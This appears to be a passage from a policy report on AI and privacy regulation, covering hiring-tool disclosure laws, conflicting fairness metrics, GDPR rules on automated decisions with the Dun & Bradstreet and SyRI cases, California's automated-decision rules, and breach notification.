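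Other states have also preferred notices. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) reports that Illinois employers have had to tell employees about certain uses of AI since January 2026, although the state has postponed its rules on how to do so. Illinois also bans uses of AI that have a discriminatory effect, whether or not the employer intended it. Connecticut will require detailed notices from October 2027 but no bias audits. However, its courts may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test their tools, whereas an audit published under New York City's law can hurt employers but will rarely help them.

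### The EU's delayed duties and its database

The EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, 2026. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education and credit (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). High-risk systems built into products have until August 2, 2028. The delay is meant to give companies time to get the technical standards they need to comply, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

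The AI Act also sets up an EU database of high-risk systems. The provider of a system on the Act's high-risk list, such as a recruitment tool, can still decide from what the system does in practice that it is not high-risk. The European Commission wanted to drop the registration requirement in these cases, but Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) reports that the attempt failed. Providers must still register the system, with less information than before, and document their reasoning.

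This duty addresses the problem that Wright and colleagues found in New York, where an employer that thinks the law doesn't apply can publish nothing. In the EU, a provider that makes the same judgement leaves an entry in the database that a regulator or journalist can question. The database will be less useful to job seekers, since private employers don't have to register the tools they use. It also won't contain selection rates for different groups.

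| Law | Main disclosures | Must publish results by group? | Start | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Bias audit summary and notice to candidates | Yes | July 2023 | Wright and colleagues |
| Illinois, HB 3773 | Notice to employees | No | January 1, 2026 | Cunningham and Witt |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Notice and explanation after an adverse decision | No | January 1, 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine; Mondaq |
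| Connecticut, SB 5 | Notice to applicants and employees | No | October 1, 2027 | Cunningham and Witt |
| EU AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems | Entry in an EU database | No | December 2, 2027 | Danish Standards; Lewis Silkin |

New York City's law is badly flawed, but it is the only one of the five under which the public could have learned about the 24 women in the example. A better version would require every large employer to file a short statement with the city, either attaching its audit or explaining why it doesn't need one. The city could then publish the statements in one place, much as Gerchick and colleagues recommend for the audits.

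### When fairness measures conflict

Publishing results doesn't settle whether they are fair. Researchers have proposed dozens of mathematical definitions of fairness, and a system that satisfies one may have to violate another.

Suppose a city uses a tool to check 1,000 benefit applications from each of two groups. Serious errors are twice as common in group A as in group B. In both groups, the tool flags 80% of the applications that contain errors and 10% of those that don't.

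| | Group A | Group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applications with errors | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 80 |
| Wrong flags | 80 | 90 |
| Share of error-free applications flagged | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 33% | 53% |
| Share of all applications flagged | 24% | 17% |

The tool is fair by Amsterdam's definition, because it wrongly flags error-free applicants at the same rate in both groups. But people in group B could object that most of the flags against them are wrong, and people in group A could object that the city investigates them more often. The impact ratio also depends on which outcome an auditor counts. It is 0.71 if the auditor compares the shares of each group that the tool flags, which fails the four-fifths guideline, and 0.92 if the auditor compares the shares it lets through, which passes.

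Better engineering can't remove this conflict. If *p* is the share of applications with errors, *t* the share of those errors that the tool catches, and *v* the share of its flags that are correct, then

*share of error-free applications flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t.*

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. If *p* differs between two groups, a tool that catches some errors can't have the same *t*, *v* and rate of wrongful flags in both groups, unless it never flags anyone wrongly. So someone has to decide which kind of equality matters most. Elisabeth IJmker, an Amsterdam city council member, argued that such questions were political and that the council had not yet dealt with them.

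The value of *p* may be wrong. A city usually learns whether an application contained errors only if someone investigates it. If caseworkers have investigated one group more often or judged it more harshly, that group's error rate will look too high in their records. The problem is worse in hiring, because an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

A tool can also look fair on each characteristic separately and still treat people with a particular combination of them unfairly. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, raised this objection to the city's correction. For example, if there are 100 error-free applicants in each of four groups, a tool might wrongly flag 15 migrant women, 5 migrant men, 5 Dutch women and 15 Dutch men. The rate is 10% for migrants, Dutch nationals, women and men alike, yet migrant women are three times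 as likely as migrant men to face a wrongful investigation. New York City's audits cover combinations of race and sex, but they may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

A disclosure law can reduce these problems by requiring organisations to publish the underlying counts as well as a ratio. With the first three rows of the table and the number of applications, anyone could calculate the other rows and argue for a different measure. Organisations should also have to announce their measure before testing, so that they can't try several and publish the most flattering one.

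### The data that audits need

All of these measures depend on knowing which groups people belong to, and in the United States that information may become scarcer. The four-fifths rule comes from guidelines that federal agencies adopted in 1978. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the guidelines unconstitutional, arguing that they pressured employers to discriminate by race to avoid unequal results. On October 16 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, submitted for final review a rule that would withdraw most of its version of the guidelines. The agency expected the change to take effect in January 2027, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026).

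Withdrawing the guidelines doesn't change the Civil Rights Act. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that rejected applicants and state regulators can still sue over a practice that disadvantages one group more than others, and that the employer must then show the practice is job-related and necessary. Auditors can also keep calculating impact ratios without a federal guideline.

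Lost data would be harder to replace. The EEOC (2026) has proposed ending the workforce reports that define the racial and ethnic categories used in New York City's audits. It also plans to propose ending the requirement that employers keep records on selection by race and sex. The two changes could remove the main federal requirement to collect these data about applicants. Some state and local requirements would remain, but employers elsewhere might stop asking applicants for this information, and the data gaps that Gerchick and colleagues found in 83% of audits would probably grow.

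By contrast, the EU's Digital Omnibus lets developers and users of all AI systems, not just high-risk ones, process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The Commission had proposed allowing this wherever it was necessary, but according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), legislators restored the requirement that a company show the processing is strictly necessary.

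## Privacy rules for systems that use personal data

A woman rejected by a biased hiring tool at least knows she didn't get the job. She may never find out that a company copied her old forum posts into a training set, or guessed from her shopping that she is pregnant.

Collecting personal data can violate privacy norms even if the data were public. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and that moving it elsewhere can violate those norms. For example, someone who described an illness on a patients' forum didn't expect a chatbot developer to use the post.

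Systems can also infer things that people never disclosed. In 2013, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel trained a model on the Facebook likes of volunteers. Given one gay man and one heterosexual man, it correctly identified which was which 88% of the time, although fewer than 5% of the gay users had liked explicitly gay groups. Profiling uses such inferences to judge people, for example when they apply for a loan, and those who are refused don't see the inferences behind the decision.

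Language models sometimes reproduce their training data too. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) examined 1,800 passages generated by GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that they suspected were memorised, and found that 604 contained text from its training data. One included a real person's name, email address, phone number and postal address, and people have no way of knowing when their details appear in a stranger's chat.

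### What the GDPR makes companies tell people

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Under Article 13, an organisation must inform people when it collects data from them. If it gets the data from another source, Article 14 normally allows it up to a month to inform them. Article 15 lets anyone ask whether an organisation is processing their data and get a copy of it.

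If the organisation makes automated decisions of the kind covered by Article 22, all three articles also require it to disclose this, give "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain the likely consequences.

Article 22 applies to decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. It allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Article 22 regulates conduct, but people need the information that the other articles require organisations to disclose before they can use it.

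A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. A Dutch court rejected this defence for three of four Uber drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated over suspected fraud. As Turki (2026) reports in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

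The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score counts as a decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it, according to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*. Before this ruling, a credit agency could also argue that it only calculated the score and that its client made the decision.

### A refused phone contract

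An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that made her credit look very good, which didn't explain the refusal.

The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain itself, and the agency appealed, claiming a trade secret. It lost in October 2019, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the customer already had enough information. She sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court said the agency should disclose her data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. It should also provide a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check these.

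In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles a company actually applied to their personal data. Neither a complicated formula alone nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because most people couldn't understand them. The company must explain which of the person's data it used and how. One acceptable method could be to tell the person how much the result would have changed with different data.

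Suppose a phone company rejects anyone with fewer than 50 points, and an applicant gets 44:

| Factor | Rule | Data on file | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past bills | 30 points if none unpaid | None unpaid | 30 |
| Time at address | 4 points a year, up to 20 | 2 years | 8 |
| District | 0 to 12 points | An average district | 6 |

A useful explanation would tell her that two more years at her address would have raised her score to 52. If she has really lived there for five years, she can correct the record, and her score becomes 56. She would also have passed, with 50 points, if she had lived in the best-rated district, which she may well think unfair.

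A company would probably prefer to mention her address history rather than the district. It must include the district in its account of the data it used, but the judgment gives it some freedom to choose which changes to illustrate. The ruling makes explanations easier to understand, but they still aren't easy to verify, because she can't recalculate the score without the formula.

The ruling on trade secrets partly makes up for this. Austrian law generally denied access to information that would reveal a trade secret, and the court held that the GDPR doesn't allow this blanket exclusion. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure protects other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. Under SB 53, by contrast, a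 developer can redact its safety framework without first showing anyone the full text.

The ruling came more than five years after the customer won her case in Austria, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. At €10 a month, the contract would have cost her about €640 in that time. Few people would litigate that long over that amount, but the judgment binds courts throughout the EU, so later applicants can benefit from it.

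### SyRI and the cost of secrecy

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined records from different government bodies to find possible benefit and tax fraud. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020), officials devised it in 2014 and four local authorities used it to draw up lists of suspects.

In February 2020, the Hague District Court ruled that the legislation behind SyRI, the Dutch government's fraud-detection system, violated the right to respect for private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that the state had good reason to fight fraud. But the government had kept the risk model and its indicators secret, partly because fraudsters might adapt to them, and it didn't have to tell people that SyRI had flagged them. The two sides disagreed about what kind of software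 SyRI was, and the court couldn't determine who was right.

The civil liberties group Liberties, in *Dutch Court Rules Welfare Surveillance System Violates ECHR*, also mentions the risk of discrimination, because authorities used SyRI in "problem neighbourhoods". If authorities search for fraud only in poor districts, they will find it only there, and outsiders cannot correct for that when the model is secret.

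The government lost the SyRI case partly because it couldn't show that the system was fair and proportionate. Putting the burden of proof on whoever withholds information gives them a strong incentive to disclose it, stronger than a fine for a missing notice. The worry that fraudsters could exploit the indicators was reasonable, but it would justify withholding them from the public, not from a judge. Civil society groups, a trade union and two writers brought the challenge, since most of the people whose data SyRI processed could not have known about the processing.

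### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency issued rules that took effect on January 1, 2026. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decision-making technology, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The rules apply to companies with annual revenue above roughly $25 million and to smaller ones that trade heavily in personal data.

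The rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about finance, housing, education, work or healthcare. A company can avoid them by using a human reviewer, but Taft's *Reminder* (2026) explains that the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This test is more precise than the GDPR's, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Companies could still meet it on paper with reviewers who almost never disagree with the software, so regulators should ask how often reviewers disagree.

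A covered company has three main duties:

- Before using the technology, it must tell people what it is for, how it uses their data and what rights they have.
- It must let them opt out, with some exceptions.
- On request, it must explain how the technology processed their data and what part the output played in the decision.

The exceptions are broad. National Law Review's *Deadline Approaches for Complying With California Rules on Automated Decision-making Technology* explains that a company needn't offer an opt-out if people can appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. An employer also needn't offer one for a tool that only assesses applicants' ability to do the job, if the tool works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Applicants will rarely be able to tell whether a tool meets those conditions.

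The Austrian customer would probably get little from these rules, because phone contracts aren't on the list. In the United States she would rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires a company that rejects someone because of a credit score to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. Businesses may also leave trade secrets out of California's notices, and they first decide what qualifies as one without a regulator or court.

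The National Law Review reports that the agency dropped a proposed duty to notify people after an adverse decision. A rejected applicant therefore has to remember an earlier notice and think to ask for an explanation. Colorado's new law requires notice within 30 days of an adverse outcome. However, Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) reports that a federal court order protects companies from enforcement for anything they do up to two weeks after the judge rules on a request to suspend the law.

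California can fine companies up to $2,633 per violation, or $7,988 if the violation is intentional. If regulators counted each person as a separate violation, a company that failed to notify 10,000 applicants could owe about $26 million, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation. The rules are less useful as an early warning, because companies had to start assessing the privacy risks of such systems in January 2026 but don't have to send the agency their first summaries until April 1, 2028.

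### Summaries of training data

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, but developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market.

Under the Commission's template, developers list the main public datasets they used, describe any data from users, and name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content they scraped. Smaller companies list fewer domains. A patient who posts on a health forum could learn that a developer had scraped the forum, but not whether it had kept her post. A small forum may not be listed at all. California's AB 2013 requires developers to say whether their data include personal information. This is useful, but it does little to distinguish large web datasets from one another, since nearly all of them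 include it.

These summaries may soon matter more. In October 2026, the Council, which represents EU governments, backed a GDPR amendment on using personal data for AI. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports the view of noyb, a privacy campaign group, that the amendment would presume companies have a "legitimate interest" in such use, so they wouldn't need consent. Mondaq's *Europe's Digital Omnibus* describes the Commission's original version more mildly, as allowing such use subject to a balancing test and safeguards.

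On either account, people could still object in some cases, but they would first have to discover that their data was being used. A list of domains is therefore a weak substitute for requiring companies to ask for consent first.

### Breach notification

Under the GDPR, an organisation that suffers a personal data breach must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected, who can then change passwords or watch their bank accounts.

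Privacy rules require organizations to report a data breach when it creates a risk of harm, so a hospital whose records are stolen must report the theft without waiting to see whether a patient suffers. SB 53, by contrast, requires a report on stolen model weights only after the theft has hurt someone. But the duty to report data breaches covers security failures, so it doesn't require a company to report that it is using its own customers' data to profile them secretly.

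The EU may relax the rule by amending the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus. The part of the Omnibus on AI has passed, but the part that amends the GDPR has not. According to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), the Council wants to extend the deadline to 96 hours and require reports only of breaches likely to cause a high risk. Parliament has not yet agreed on its position, and EU leaders hope to finish the whole package by the end of 2027.

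The higher threshold would matter much more than the extra day. Suppose that of 100 breaches, 10 pose a high risk, 60 a lower one and 30 hardly any. Companies now report 70 of these to the regulator, but would report only 10 under the higher threshold. That would spare them a lot of paperwork, and Mondaq's *Digital omnibus a victory for technology or commerciality* mentions "breach notification fatigue". But several small leaks from the same chatbot can reveal a flaw before a large one happens, and the regulator would no longer receive most of those warnings.

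American experience suggests that breach notification does some good. In 2004, the data broker ChoicePoint discovered that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had obtained personal records from it. When it began notifying people in early 2005, only California had a breach notification law in force, so the company at first told only about 35,000 Californians. After other states protested, it told about 110,000 people elsewhere. Many states then passed their own notification laws.

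Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti could estimate the effect of breach disclosure laws in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011) because states adopted the laws at different times. Using identity theft complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, they compared the change in states that adopted a law with the change in states that had not yet adopted one. For example, if complaints rose from 1,000 to 1,170 in a state without a law and from 1,000 to 1,100 in a similar state with one, the law would seem to have cut complaints by about 6%. The method accounts for lasting differences between states and for national trends.

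One study found that data breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most about 35% of identity thefts with a known cause, so the reduction in all identity theft may have been only about 2%. An early version, with data up to 2006, found no statistically significant effect.

Complaints are an imperfect measure because most victims never contact the commission. Breach notices may also make people more likely to complain, which would hide some of the benefit. Security improvements by national companies would hide some of it too, since they also protect customers in states without a law. But states that adopted laws early may have been taking other steps against fraud, which could make the laws look more effective than they were. I think the study makes a small benefit likely, but it can't show whether it came from companies protecting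 data better or from customers reacting faster.

### When checking a system requires private data

A company can't test whether its software treats ethnic groups equally without knowing or guessing people's ethnicity. The GDPR prohibits processing such data unless a specific exception applies. The Digital Omnibus includes an exception for correcting bias. According to Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus*, the Commission proposed that a company using this exception must show that other data wouldn't be enough, protect the sensitive data, and delete them once it has finished.

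An auditor can test for a gap in approval rates between two groups using sensitive data from only a sample of customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap between rates of 50% and 60%, the auditor needs about 390 people from each group. A lender with a million customers could therefore run this test with sensitive data on fewer than 800 of them. Smaller gaps and smaller groups require larger samples.

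The main alternative to asking people about a sensitive trait is to estimate it. US law generally bars lenders from asking about race outside mortgage lending, so regulators have estimated it from surnames and addresses. This spares customers an intrusive question, but it gets many individuals wrong and still involves inferring a sensitive trait. A voluntary survey, with the answers held by an auditor the lender can't overrule, would often be better.

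Keeping logs can also conflict with privacy rules. Investigators need records of what a system did, and from December 2027 the AI Act will require users of stand-alone high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But the GDPR requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than necessary, and chat logs can contain medical worries or confessions. In 2025 a US court made OpenAI preserve ChatGPT conversations for several months, including ones that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers wanted evidence for a copyright case. Fixed retention periods and restricted access reduce the privacy risk, though any stored log can still leak.

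### Do unread notices matter?

Most people don't read privacy notices. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 543 students to join a fictitious social network. About three-quarters skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service that required them to hand over their first-born child. Privacy notices do little to help ordinary users choose between services.

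Regulators can use a company's privacy notice against it even if no customer has read the notice. Mondaq's *California Privacy In 2026* (2026) describes a settlement that California's attorney general reached with Healthline, a health website, after arguing that it had used sensitive health information for advertising in a way that was incompatible with its stated purposes. This works only if the notice is specific. A company that reserves the right to use data "to improve our services" has promised almost nothing, which is why California's new rules don't accept a generic purpose.

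The right of access is more useful to journalists and litigants because it gives them facts about real people. In 2017, under the law that preceded the GDPR, the journalist Judith Duportail obtained 800 pages of her data from the dating app Tinder and wrote about them. Six Uber drivers asked how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company, to disclose specified data and meaningful information about some of their automated decisions.

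The Commission's version of the Digital Omnibus could make such cases harder to win. Turki describes a study for the European Trade Union Institute that applied the proposed amendments to four past workplace cases. It concluded that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker made it to get evidence for an employment dispute rather than to protect their data. The institute represents workers' interests, but its concern seems justified, since the employer often holds the only evidence.

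The Council's narrower text would let a company treat a request as excessive if the company can demonstrate "an abusive intention", as when someone sends large numbers of similar requests solely to cause harm. A request from a driver who wants to know why an app cut his pay should not count as excessive under that test, even if he plans to use the answer in court.
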